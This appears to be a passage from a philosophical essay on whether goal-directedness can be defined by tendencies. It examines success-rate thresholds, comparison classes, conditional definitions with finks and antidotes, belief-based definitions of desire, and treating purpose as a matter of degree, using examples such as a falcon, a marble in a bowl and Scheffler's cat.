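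The ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate may seem more promising, because it can rank the falcon above the marble. Suppose a falcon that flew about at random would catch a pigeon in 1 attack out of 10,000. Its actual rate of 0.10 is 1,000 times as high. Suppose also that the marble's resting place takes up 1% of the area of the bowl, so a marble placed at random would be there 1% of the time. The marble's actual rate of 0.99 is only 99 times as high. With a threshold of 500, only the falcon qualifies.

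This result depends on the size of the bowl. In a bowl ten times as wide, the same resting place takes up 0.01% of the area. If the marble still returns after 99 pushes out of 100, its ratio rises to 9,900, well above the falcon's, even though moving a marble to a wider bowl does not give it a purpose.

Strength can also mean the range of disturbances a system can deal with. Nagel used this idea when he said that systems can be more or less directively organised. It ranks two systems clearly when one can handle every disturbance the other can, and more. But suppose one animal keeps its body temperature steady in air between −10°C and 25°C, and another does so between 10°C and 45°C. Neither range includes the other, and each covers 35 degrees. One could rank the animals by which temperatures they are more likely to meet, but then the ranking depends on where they live.

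### Which circumstances count

The same question arises for success rates, since any rate is an average over a set of circumstances. The comparison class is that set, together with the weight each circumstance has in the average.

Suppose a hawk catches its prey in 90% of its attacks in open fields and in 10% of its attacks in woodland. If *w* is the weight given to open fields, its overall success rate is

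*0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)*.

With 80% of the weight on fields and 20% on woodland, the rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. With the weights reversed, it is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the same hawk's attacks have a purpose under the first weighting but not the second.

If we judge the tendency by the places where the hawk actually hunts, someone could take away the purpose of its attacks by releasing it in a forest. This fits badly with the system-property account, which Tugby describes as treating goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property that depends on how a system is organised. We could instead use the places where the hawk's ancestors hunted, but defenders of the account want it to cover machines and even systems that came together by accident, which have no ancestors.

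Another option is to judge each place separately instead of averaging across them. The hawk's attacks would then have a purpose in fields but not in woodland. But if the hawk followed a fleeing pigeon from a field into the trees, the chase would lose its purpose at the edge of the wood.

The marble's score also depends on a comparison class. It returns after 99 pushes out of 100 because most of the pushes are gentle. If half of them sent it over the rim, its rate would be at most 0.5, and if it were repeatedly placed at random spots in the room, its rate would be close to zero. A critic of the marble objection could rightly say that the marble scores high only because the test is easy, but a harder test would affect the falcon's score too, since a falcon released in a cellar or under water catches nothing. To lower the marble's score without lowering the falcon's, the critic needs a reason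 to include random placements in the room but exclude releases in a cellar.

Theories of health face a similar problem. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defines a normal function as a contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical in a reference class, meaning an age group of one sex of a species. Whether an organ is working normally therefore depends on which organisms one compares it with. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy*, asks what makes some reference classes appropriate and others not. Boorse calls the appropriate ones "natural", but Kingma points out that a class of all and only the people with a certain disease also occurs in nature. If doctors used that class, the effects of the disease would be typical and so count as normal.

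The choice of situations matters as much as the choice of organisms. The philosopher Amanda Thorell notes that liver failure is a typical response to an overdose of paracetamol, and scurvy a typical response to a lack of vitamin C. Among people who have taken an overdose, a failing liver is doing what livers typically do. Medicine still treats it as pathological, so typical behaviour in a situation cannot be the only standard.

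### More than vagueness

The word "bald" is useful even though no exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who are not. If tendency accounts were imprecise only in this way, the lack of a threshold would be a weak objection to them.

Other properties, like the strength of a tendency, can also be measured in several ways and in different circumstances. Baldness depends on where a man's hairs are as well as how many he has. Someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. People usually know from the conversation which comparison they have in mind, and the same might be true of tendencies. On Manley and Wasserman's analysis of dispositions, how large a share of cases is enough already depends partly on the speaker's context. If the same were true of goals, whether a hawk's attack had a purpose would depend partly on who was talking about it. A defender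 who regards purpose as a feature of the hawk's own organisation cannot easily accept that.

The wrong ordering of the falcon and the marble is harder to explain as vagueness. With "bald", the clear cases are at opposite ends of the scale, and the doubtful ones lie between them. A line drawn at some middling number of hairs might be disputed, but it would still get the clear cases right. With success rates, any line in the middle puts the falcon and the marble, two fairly clear cases, on the wrong sides. More precision would not help, because success rate is the wrong scale.

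Taken alone, then, Tugby's remark that any specific number would seem "somewhat arbitrary" is a weaker point, because it shows only that the concept, much like "bald", has no sharp boundary.

Boorse acknowledges a similar gap in his theory of health. In his view, an organ functions abnormally when its efficiency falls more than a certain distance below the average for its reference class, and this distance "can only be conventionally chosen". He thinks the exact line seldom matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard, such as the ineffective breathing caused by emphysema.

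The reply that rival theories are no more precise than Boorse's is a good one for functions, because the clear cases are in the right order. In Boorse's own examples, the lens of the human eye focuses light on the retina in nearly everyone, and this is its function. A squirrel might once be saved from a car because its tail caught in a crack, but this would not make protection from cars a function of squirrels' tails. A wide range of thresholds would give the right answer in both cases. The same reply is not available for tendency accounts of goals until they have a measure that works as well for the falcon and the marble.

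Even in medicine, a threshold set by convention can cause problems. *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* warns that doctors may treat normal conditions as diseases if there is no accepted way to set the threshold. The paper proposes keeping social values out of the theory of dysfunction but letting human interests play a part in the theory of disease.

One could also use human interests to decide which tendencies count as purposes. Bedau considers a proposal on which a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an appropriate interest in the state it maintains. He objects that there would then have been no goals before there were people, and that undiscovered forms of life would have none now. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough, since caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

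Ideally, the organism's needs would set the threshold. *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011) introduces a revision of Boorse's theory meant to explain, in naturalistic terms, why organs ought to perform their functions at appropriate rates in appropriate situations. If the right rate for an organ depends on what the organism needs to survive and reproduce, the threshold for a goal might too. Suppose a falcon uses 20 kilojoules of energy in each attack and gets 1,000 from a pigeon. It then recovers the energy it uses if 1 attack in 50 succeeds, so a rate of 1 in 10 is easily enough. This threshold comes from the falcon's way of life, so it is not arbitrary. The marble has no needs, so it does not qualify as having a goal.

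But the account was supposed to cover heat-seeking missiles, which have no needs either. The threshold also gives the wrong result for a bad hunter. A falcon that caught a pigeon in only 1 of 60 attacks would use 1,200 kilojoules for every 1,000 it gained and slowly starve, but it would still be attacking pigeons in order to catch them.

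## Failed goals, rival goals and conditional definitions

A falcon that never caught anything would still be attacking pigeons in order to catch them. It might be young or slow, or live where the pigeons are too quick for it. Its attacks cannot get their goal from past success, since it has had none.

Richard Taylor raised this difficulty in 1950, and later critics of the system-property account developed it. Lowell Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories and complained in 1997 that they ignore "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

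A defender can reply by appealing to the record of a whole kind of system. A missile that chases a decoy flare misses its aircraft, but other missiles of the same model have hit theirs, so observers know what this one was pursuing. This reply works for occasional failures, but not for a faulty model that has never hit anything, or for Tugby's example of scientists who search for an element that does not exist. Plasticity requires that the search could reach the element by different routes, and no route leads to it. Nissen and Garson also point out that negative feedback arguably needs signals from the target, which a nonexistent target cannot send.

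### A cat at an empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler found that the obvious remedy, no longer requiring behaviour to reach its goal, creates a new problem. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. If the crouching can have a goal that the cat doesn't reach, the goal may be to catch a mouse, but it may just as well be to catch a bird, since the cat catches neither. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Without a successful hunt to single out one outcome as the goal, the crouching is compatible with indefinitely many.

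Tugby illustrates the problem with his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents were too deeply asleep to come. The crying might have been for milk, play or a cuddle. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then no fact, even an undiscovered one, made it true that the crying was for milk. Most people would think there was such a fact about what the crying was for, but system-property theorists cannot appeal to the baby's intention, because intention is one of the notions they want to do without.

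Even a clear pattern of outcomes can suggest the wrong goal. Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses its target, so it usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. It does this from many starting positions and however the prey dodges. By the criteria of plasticity and persistence, its goal is to wound, although in Ehring's example it is trying to kill.

Ehring's story becomes believable if we add that the bird eats only what it kills and keeps attacking a wounded animal whenever it can. A bird whose goal was to wound would stop after the first strike. The two birds therefore differ in what they would do next, even if the prey always escapes before either can do it.

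### What the cat would have done

Woodfield observed in 1976 that system-property theorists should define goals by what a system would do and not by what it has done. Tugby formulates such a definition for Scheffler's cat, which comes to this:

*The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means.*

"By persistent means" requires the cat to adjust its behaviour if the mouse runs. The empty hole is no longer a problem, because the definition concerns what would happen if a mouse came out. But the definition has the same form as the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, and Tugby argues that it has the same counterexamples.

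One kind of counterexample comes from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who in 1994 described a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, yet current would not flow if a conductor touched it. Martin called this machine an electro-fink, and a fink is anything that removes a disposition just when someone tests for it. In Tugby's version for the cat, the owner would hand over salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so the conditional is false, even though the cat had been waiting for a mouse.

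People can be finkish without any special mechanism. Nissen had already described a person whose goal is to unlock a door but who would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another whose goal is to lift a heavy weight but who would pull a muscle trying. Tugby gives a similar example with another of Scheffler's animals, a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door to get out. If the door opened, the dog would feel the bitter cold on its nose and decide to stay. The conditional then suggests that the dog had been pawing in order to stay inside.

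Adding "and the dog's goal did not change" would give the right answer, but it would use the word "goal" to define what a goal is. David Lewis found a way to exclude finks from the analysis of dispositions without this kind of circularity. Finks generally work by changing one of the thing's intrinsic properties, meaning properties that belong to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Lewis therefore required the thing to keep the property that underlies the disposition for long enough to respond. Applied to the cat, the amended definition is roughly:

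*The cat's crouching at time t is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out at t and the cat to keep certain physical and psychological properties until a later time t′, the cat would catch it by persistent means.*

The salmon changes the cat's state of mind, so the salmon case no longer counts against the definition. But one still has to say which properties the cat must keep, and for how long. Describing them as whatever makes the cat want a mouse would put a purpose word, "want", back into the definition.

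Lewis's amendment does not help with what philosophers call antidotes, which interfere without changing the thing itself. In an example from Alexander Bird, a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing radiation, apparently without altering the uranium's intrinsic properties. A very clean sheet of glass in front of the hole would do the same for the cat. If a mouse came out, the cat would spring, with its hunting abilities intact, and hit the glass. The amended conditional is false, but the cat was still waiting for a mouse. Tugby suggests that Ehring's bird could also be such a case if its prey cast unusual shadows that disoriented it.

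Finks and antidotes make the conditional false when the disposition is present, whereas a mimic makes it true when the disposition is absent. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart on hearing it, so the dish would break if struck. Scheffler pointed out that his crouching cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared. By the same kind of conditional, the crouching would count as directed at cream, and Tugby treats this as a mimicked goal.

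The comparison is not exact, because the dish is not fragile, whereas the cat is disposed to drink cream. But that disposition has no connection to the crouching. A defender could try to supply one by requiring that the crouching make the outcome more likely. This would exclude the cream, since crouching at a mousehole does nothing to bring cream. But a cat might lie by the same hole because a hot pipe runs under the floor. It would catch a mouse if one came out, and lying there makes a catch more likely, yet it is there to keep warm.

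### The "no obstacles" proviso

Woodfield, who was not himself a system-property theorist, suggested that Braithwaite could say of such cases that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if there had been no obstacles. He also counted the absence of anything essential as an obstacle. The glass, the salmon and the shadows all seem to be obstacles, so the proviso would deal with them, but it needs a definition of "obstacle".

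A list of everything that could stop a cat from catching a mouse would never be complete. It would have to include glass, salmon and shadows, but also earthquakes, barking dogs and indefinitely many other things.

If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso is trivial. The definition then means only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it, which is true of any cat and any outcome. It is also true of the marble in its bowl, which would climb over the rim if nothing prevented it and nothing essential, such as a hard enough push, were missing. The marble would then have the goal of leaving the bowl as well as staying in it.

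In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan sees the same danger in theories that link desires to dispositions. If a disposition's triggering conditions are broad enough, anyone who desires something must be disposed to bring it about, because they would do so if they could.

A more promising idea is to consider only ideal or ordinary conditions. Tugby objects that we would already need some idea of the dog's goal to decide which conditions are ideal. A closed door hinders a dog that wants to leave but helps one that wants to stay warm. Ordinary conditions, meaning those that usually hold, can be identified without knowing the goal, but using them gives the wrong result for the uranium. Boron rods are an ordinary part of many reactors, yet the uranium in those reactors is still disposed to chain-react.

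Tugby does not claim to have ruled out every conditional definition. Manley and Wasserman's analysis requires success in only a suitable proportion of cases, so it would allow for an occasional failure caused by a sheet of glass, but it again raises the question of how large the proportion must be. Tugby thinks the conditionals hold because the system has a goal, not the other way round, so he treats goal-directedness as an irreducible power.

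### Goals that nothing could reach

Some goals could not be achieved under any circumstances. Ehring's example is Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. The search for a missing element is different, because we can say what would have happened if the element had existed and the scientists had looked in the right place. Removing obstacles would not help Smith, because a law of nature stops him. A defender could consider worlds with different laws, but would then have to say which laws, and why Smith's actual behaviour should depend on what happens under them.

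Mathematics provides harder cases. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square of the same area as a given circle with only a straightedge and compass. Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that this is impossible, so there are no circumstances in which Hobbes would have succeeded. On the standard theory of conditionals, a conditional is automatically true if its "if" clause is impossible. "If there were a way to square the circle, Hobbes would find it" is therefore true, but it would also be true with a goldfish in place of Hobbes.

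Tugby discusses one possible solution, which is to explain people's impossible goals by their ability to intend the impossible, and to give a different account of goals that do not involve intention. He notes that this would leave us without the unified account of goal-directedness that system-property theorists wanted.

### The world as the agent believes it to be

Philosophers have also tried to define desire by what an agent is disposed to do. The simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition includes too much, since a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to stutter but may not want to. It also has trouble with mistakes. Someone who wants milk may walk to a shop that has closed down, even though going there does not tend to get them milk.

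Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, dealt with mistakes by bringing in the agent's beliefs. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes his definition, which is in essence:

*An agent desires that P if and only if the agent is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true in a world where the agent's beliefs were true.*

If the shop were still open, as the shopper believes, walking there would tend to produce milk. If Scheffler's cat has beliefs, and believes that a mouse is about to come out of the hole, the definition handles the empty hole in the same way. It also handles the glass, because the cat believes that nothing stands between it and the hole. The definition needs no list of obstacles, because the agent's beliefs determine which circumstances count. The salmon is harder to exclude, because the cat may have no belief about what its owner will do.

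The definition does not help when an agent fails without being mistaken about anything. Suppose a darts player aims at the bullseye, knows that she hits it with 1 throw in 20, and has no false beliefs. The actual world is then one where all her beliefs are true, and she still usually misses. Whether her throws "tend" to hit the bullseye depends on how strong a tendency has to be, which is the original threshold problem.

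The definition also still includes too much. The woman with the stutter satisfies it, since stuttering brings about stuttering whatever she believes. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) reports an objection by the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which a demon implants a chip that makes a man turn on any radio he believes he can turn on. The man satisfies the definition but need not want the radios on. Someone who uses "goal" in the wide sense could accept that turning on radios has become a goal of his behaviour, much as warming a room is a goal of a thermostat's behaviour. It is harder to accept that stuttering is a goal of the woman's behaviour.

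The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter theory, on which desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This excludes the stutter, because the woman is not disposed to do other things that she thinks would make her stutter. But Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who does not want to double fault, yet becomes so nervous that he is disposed to serve in a way he believes will make him do so.

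Impossible goals remain difficult too. If Smith believes that his engine can exceed the speed of light, we apply Stalnaker's definition by considering a world where it can, which seems right. But Hobbes's belief is not true in any possible world. Stalnaker also identified the content of a desire with the set of possible worlds in which it comes true. That set is empty for both squaring the circle and finding the largest prime number, so the two desires would have the same content, although people who have them do quite different things. Some philosophers say that attitudes towards the impossible are wishes and not desires, but "wish" does not adequately describe the attitude of someone who worked at the problem for years.

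### Does ascribing the beliefs require knowing the desires?

Stalnaker defined belief in terms of desire as well. To believe that P, on his account, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs were true. If these two definitions were all we had, we could not tell from the cat's crouching what it wanted. It might want a mouse and believe that one is about to come out, or want cream and believe that bowls of cream come out of mouseholes. Scheffler's problem of rival goals therefore arises again, because each goal can be paired with a belief that would explain the crouching.

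Watching the cat elsewhere would help identify its goal. If it ignored a bowl of cream in the kitchen, the cream hypothesis would look less plausible, though one could save it by supposing that the cat believed the cream had gone off. An observer could work out the cat's desires from its beliefs, or the reverse, but would need to know one of them first.

Stalnaker held that belief is also a kind of indication. A state indicates that P if, under optimal conditions, the agent is in that state only when P is true, and is in it because P, or something that entails P, is true. The rings of a tree indicate its age. If, under optimal conditions, the cat is in a certain state only when it smells or hears a mouse in the hole, that state is about a mouse and not about cream. An observer can find this out by studying the state's causes, without first knowing what the cat wants. Desire still matters,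 because its connection with action makes the cat's state a belief, which tree rings are not.

Whether this avoids circularity depends on what "optimal conditions" are. Barry Loewer, in a passage that Stanley quotes, says that a successful theory of this type must specify these conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. If optimal conditions are those in which the cat is not mistaken about mice, the theory assumes what it is meant to explain, as the "no obstacles" proviso did. Even a successful version would apply only to agents with beliefs, which leaves out thermostats and sperm cells.

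### Strength of tendency towards what?

A threshold applies to the strength of a tendency towards a given outcome in given circumstances, so it cannot determine which outcome or circumstances to consider. Suppose Scheffler's cat would catch a mouse in 4 out of 10 cases where one came out of the hole, and would drink the cream in 19 out of 20 cases where someone put down a bowl. A threshold of 0.5 excludes the mouse and includes the cream, and a threshold of 0.3 includes both. No threshold includes only the mouse, which is what the cat is waiting for. If we count only evenings like this one, when nothing comes out of the hole and nobody brings cream, both rates are zero.

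Ehring's bird example leads to the same result even when the circumstances stay fixed. If 90 of the bird's attacks in 100 end in a wound and 2 in a kill, any threshold low enough to include killing also includes wounding. The falcon's success rate is 1 in 10 if its goal is to catch the pigeon, but if its goal were only to chase pigeons away, the same attacks might succeed nearly every time.

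## Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Defenders of tendency accounts most often reply to the argument against thresholds by denying its assumption that behaviour either has a purpose or lacks one. In their view, one system is more goal-directed than another, just as one person is taller than another, and nobody has to find the height at which people start to be tall. Tugby finds this answer in Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite, and Nagel, who all held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees.

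Without a threshold, very simple cases are hard to exclude. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to accept them in a 1950 paper, since Tugby reports that they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle swings back to north from any direction, but the wheel only stops in one place more often than it otherwise would, perhaps at number 17 on one spin in five instead of one in 37. If even the wheel is goal-directed to a small degree, the marble in its bowl can be too, and Tugby wonders why system-property theorists do not simply accept this.

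### Nagel's range of variations

Anyone who treats goal-directedness as purely a matter of degree has to say how the degree is measured. Nagel measured it by the range of primary variations that a system can compensate for. By this measure, the body that can add 300 watts by shivering ranks above the bodies that can add only 30 or 1, and there is no minimum wattage for directive organisation.

The ranking is easy because each range contains the next. But a falcon compensates for gusts and swerving pigeons, while a marble compensates for pushes up the side of its bowl, so neither range contains the other. Tugby suggests that the marble could count as less goal-directed than a homing missile because it returns only in a fairly narrow range of circumstances, those inside the bowl. Calling this range narrower than the missile's, however, requires a unit that covers both pushes on a marble and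 turns by an aircraft, and Nagel's measure does not provide one.

Nagel used his independence requirement to exclude the marble, and he used degrees only to compare the systems that remained. A defender who gives up that requirement has to include the marble in the ranking and hope that it comes out near the bottom.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Two biologists at Duke University have turned these ideas into numbers. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put off the search for a definition and measured systems that people generally agree are goal-directed. Their measure of persistence is

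*P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)*,

where *N* is the number of moves a thing makes, *G* the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* the probability that a random move would do so. On an open line *R* is 0.5, because half of all random moves go the right way. If 52 moves in 100 are good, *P* is 0.02 divided by 0.5, or 0.04. Next to a wall, where only one possible move in three leads towards the goal, the same 52 good moves would give a *P* of about 0.28. The formula therefore corrects for the baseline.

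Lee and McShea measured plasticity by how much longer a thing's path to its goal becomes as it starts farther away. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds *S* centimetres of path, plasticity is 1/*S*, so something that always heads straight for its goal scores 1. They did not simply ask whether a thing can reach its goal from different starting points, because on a line or a flat surface without barriers, even something that moves at random gets there eventually.

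Lee and McShea applied both measures to films of the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble into a random new direction, and their straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Through most of the channel their persistence was around 0.04, meaning that only about 52 moves in 100 went up the gradient. Their plasticity was 0.71 when Lee and McShea drew the finishing line at one point in the channel and 0.50 when they drew it further up the gradient.

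The other subject was a person who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Over 40 trials, the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at most distances and was higher within about four grid units of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only about 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added between five and six steps.

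The person was thus more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea warn against reading much into this, because the two tasks were so different. They note that a person placed in the bacteria's solution would worry about drowning, not food. They still conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. Someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of them slightly helpful, is persistent but takes a very long path. Someone who mostly dawdles but occasionally dashes a long way straight towards the goal is less persistent but takes a shorter path.

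The plasticity figures for the bacteria include only those that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favours short paths, though they doubt that it distorts the slope. This weakness matters for the threshold problem because measuring the falcon's plasticity in the same way would leave out the nine attacks in ten that fail.

These measures also fail to put the marble near the bottom. In a bowl of honey, the marble sinks back without overshooting, so every move brings it closer to the lowest point and its path is never longer than it has to be. It scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the bacteria and the person. Lee and McShea could fairly object that they offer no cut-off and do not claim that a score can show whether something is goal-directed. They intend the measures for systems that people already agree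 are goal-directed. But someone who holds that goal-directedness is only a matter of degree cannot begin by sorting systems into those that have it and those that do not.

### Systems directed by their surroundings

McShea also has a theory of what makes things persistent and plastic, although the measurements do not depend on it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe a goal-directed thing as moving inside a larger structure, called a field, that directs it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. It is persistent because the sound is still there to steer by wherever a disturbance pushes it, and plastic because it can start from anywhere within the sound. A ball thrown through the air has no such guidance, so it does not return to its old path after a gust deflects it.

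Some fields are very large. At night, a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to keep rolling its ball of dung straight away from the pile over uneven ground, so that other beetles do not steal it. Other fields come from the things they direct. Cells in an embryo release substances that spread across large parts of it, and the resulting differences in concentration affect how each cell develops. In a young fruit fly, these gradients help to determine where the head and limbs will be. McShea and Babcock think that genes alone could not do this, because a cell's genes contain no information about where in the embryo the cell is.

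McShea and Babcock reject the idea that purpose is all-or-none and belongs only to living things. Their view also suggests judging a tendency only in circumstances inside the field. It would be unfair to test a bacterium where there is no food gradient or a falcon in a dark cellar. By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to test a marble outside its bowl, because the bowl and gravity together direct it. The field view thus gives a reason to leave out the cellar, but it also leaves out the circumstances in which the marble does badly.

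This approach also places part of a thing's goal-directedness outside the thing. McShea and Babcock point out that a sunflower's internal machinery for turning its head has no information about where the sun is without the light. If the degree of goal-directedness depends on the light as well as the flower, it can change from hour to hour while the flower stays the same. Lee and McShea accept this and compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which also depends on both an organism and its environment. Their view is incompatible with locating purpose solely in a system's own organisation.

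### A suitable proportion of cases

Philosophers who study dispositions have a similar problem with words like "fragile". In *A gradable approach to dispositions* (2007), Manley and Wasserman argued that earlier theories could not explain why dispositions come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional such as "the glass would break if it were dropped" is either true or not. They proposed the analysis already described, which relies on a suitable proportion of cases.

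Their next paper, *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), added other reasons for counting many cases instead of relying on one. A sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force, is not fragile. A crystal glass is still fragile even if one odd way of dropping it would leave it whole. The same seems true of tendencies towards goals. A hen might catch a pigeon that flew into her at just the right angle, and a falcon might always lose a pigeon that dived into a well, but neither fact matters much to how strongly the bird tends to catch pigeons.

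Context determines what proportion is suitable, much as it determines what counts as "tall". Suppose a tumbler would break in 40 falls out of 100. The parents of a toddler might call it fragile, while a dealer in antique crystal might call it sturdy. They can agree on how often it would break and still use different standards for "fragile".

Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree answers part of the worry that a hawk's purpose would depend on who was talking about it. The speaker would choose how strong a tendency must be to count as "goal-directed", but the strength of the hawk's tendency would still be a fact about the hawk. Comparisons do not need such a standard, since one can find out which of two glasses would break in more falls without deciding whether either is fragile.

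### Vetter's objections

One of Vetter's objections concerns chance. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. The plate is plainly fragile, but it is never strictly true that it *would* break, since it might not. The proportion of falls in which it would break is therefore zero. By the same measure, a falcon with a one-in-ten chance of success in every kind of attack would have no tendency to catch pigeons.

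Manley and Wasserman foresaw cases involving chance and suggested replacing "would" with "would probably". They added that this was not enough to capture degrees, because a fall that is very likely to break a plate should count for more than one that is only fairly likely to. Vetter objects that context would then have to set two standards, one for how many falls are enough and another for how probable breaking must be. The change would also not help with the falcon, since each of its attacks would probably fail. Vetter instead uses the fully specific cases mentioned earlier, which include even the outcomes of chance events. The plate then breaks in about 99 out of 100 such cases, and the falcon succeeds in about 10 out of 100.

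She also asks what a "suitable proportion" is suitable for. Unlike "most" or "a high proportion", "suitable" means nothing by itself. If the proportion only has to be suitable for calling the thing fragile, the analysis is circular: a glass is fragile when it would break in as many cases as a fragile glass would.

The proportions also vary widely. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing would break in at least 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. Manley and Wasserman describe a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening but would do so on only about a third of evenings. If fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, the figure may be below 1%, because in most situations a glass stands safely in a cupboard. Vetter concludes that if "suitable" can mean anything from almost never to almost always, it does not really specify a quantity.

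Manley and Wasserman allow so much variation because some dispositions have no particular trigger. A talkative man talks when he is happy or sad, alone or in company, so they can say only that he would talk in a suitable proportion of all situations. Vetter agrees that this is a good reason, but she still wants to know how context fixes the proportion.

The comparison with "tall" suggests an answer. A tall seedling may be 10 centimetres high and a tall building 200 metres, yet in both cases the word means taller than most things of that sort. Vetter herself observes that fragile things break in a larger share of all situations than things that are not fragile, even though both shares are tiny. A suitable proportion could therefore be one that is high compared with other relevant things. Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, also use comparisons to build on Manley and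 Wasserman, but they apply these comparisons to general statements about kinds of things and connect the result to causes.

Vetter prefers to say instead that a fragile vase is one that can break easily. The required proportion would then be low for every disposition. This would suit the falcon, but behaviour can easily bring about many things that it is not for, such as a twisted ankle when someone runs for a bus. The comparative reading does not exclude the marble either. A marble in a bowl returns to its starting point far more often than one on a table, so its tendency is very strong compared with that of other marbles.

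### One scale or several

Measuring purpose on a single scale requires combining the range of disturbances a system can handle, how reliably it succeeds, and how many routes it can take to its goal. Systems often rank high on one of these and low on another. A thermostat corrects one kind of disturbance almost without fail, while a falcon copes with wind, trees and swerving pigeons but usually fails to catch its prey.

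Lee and McShea suggest comparing successive generations of floor-sweeping robot. Suppose the old model scores 0.4 for persistence and 0.2 for plasticity, and the new one scores 0.1 and 0.7. If the two scores have equal weight, the new robot scores higher overall, by 0.40 to 0.30. If persistence has three times the weight of plasticity, the old one scores higher, by 0.35 to 0.25. We can't determine which weights to use from facts about the robots.

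Routes are hard even to count. A falcon that can pass a tree on the left or the right has two routes, or infinitely many if slightly different paths on each side count separately. But if they do, the marble also has infinitely many, since it can reach the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side. To say that the falcon has more routes, one has to group similar paths, and the answer depends on how finely one groups them.

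A defender can accept all this and give up the single scale. Lee and McShea compare goal-directedness to intelligence, which may have several components that do not always occur together. On this view, some pairs of systems have no overall ranking, just as there may be no answer to whether a good mathematician is more intelligent than a good novelist. This is a reasonable position for a biologist who wants to know whether one migrating bird is more persistent than another. It is less helpful for comparing the falcon and the marble, because the claim that the marble has only a little purpose depends on an overall ranking.

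### Shares of infinitely many cases

Even a single component can be hard to compare. The cases in which a thing might show its tendency differ in distance, angle and speed, so there are infinitely many of them, and counting them does not give a proportion. For example, there are just as many distances between 0 and 50 centimetres as between 0 and 1 metre, because each distance in the shorter range pairs with its double in the longer one. Anyone who calls the shorter range half of the longer one has already chosen a way of weighting the cases.

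The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a toad catches every insect that lands within 50 centimetres of it and none that land further away. A lizard needs a run-up, so it catches only insects that land between 60 centimetres and 1 metre away. Consider all landings within a metre:

| | Equal weight to equal distances | Equal weight to equal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Toad | 50% | 25% |
| Lizard | 40% | 64% |

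The toad has the stronger tendency to catch insects if equal distances get equal weight, but the lizard does if equal areas get equal weight. The columns differ because the inner half of the distance covers only a quarter of the circle's area. Comparing tendencies therefore still requires a weighting, even though it doesn't require a threshold. Vetter reports that Manley and Wasserman had their own concerns about comparing proportions.

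Choosing area on the grounds that insects land evenly over the ground would make the strength of the tendency depend on where insects land. This is the same problem as with the hawk, whose success rate changed with the amount of woodland. No weighting is necessary if one animal succeeds in every case where the other does, and in some others too. A toad that could reach 70 centimetres would be at least as good as the first toad however one weighted the distances. But this kind of comparison, like that of Nagel's nested ranges, leaves most pairs unranked.

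Lee and McShea avoid some of the difficulty by dividing the channel and the metal plate into bands and calculating persistence separately for each band, rather than averaging. This shows how persistence changes with distance, which is more informative than a single number. However, it does not measure the overall persistence of the bacterium or the person, so a defender who is content with such descriptions no longer has one degree of purpose to assign to each system.

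### Yes-or-no questions about purpose

Even if purpose is a matter of degree, we can still ask whether a behaviour has one. Okasha points out, in discussing animal minds, that a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear cases on either side. A man with no hair is clearly bald, even if baldness is a matter of degree. Someone who defends the degree view of purpose could similarly answer yes for a falcon, no for a stone lying on the ground, and neither yes nor no for things in between.

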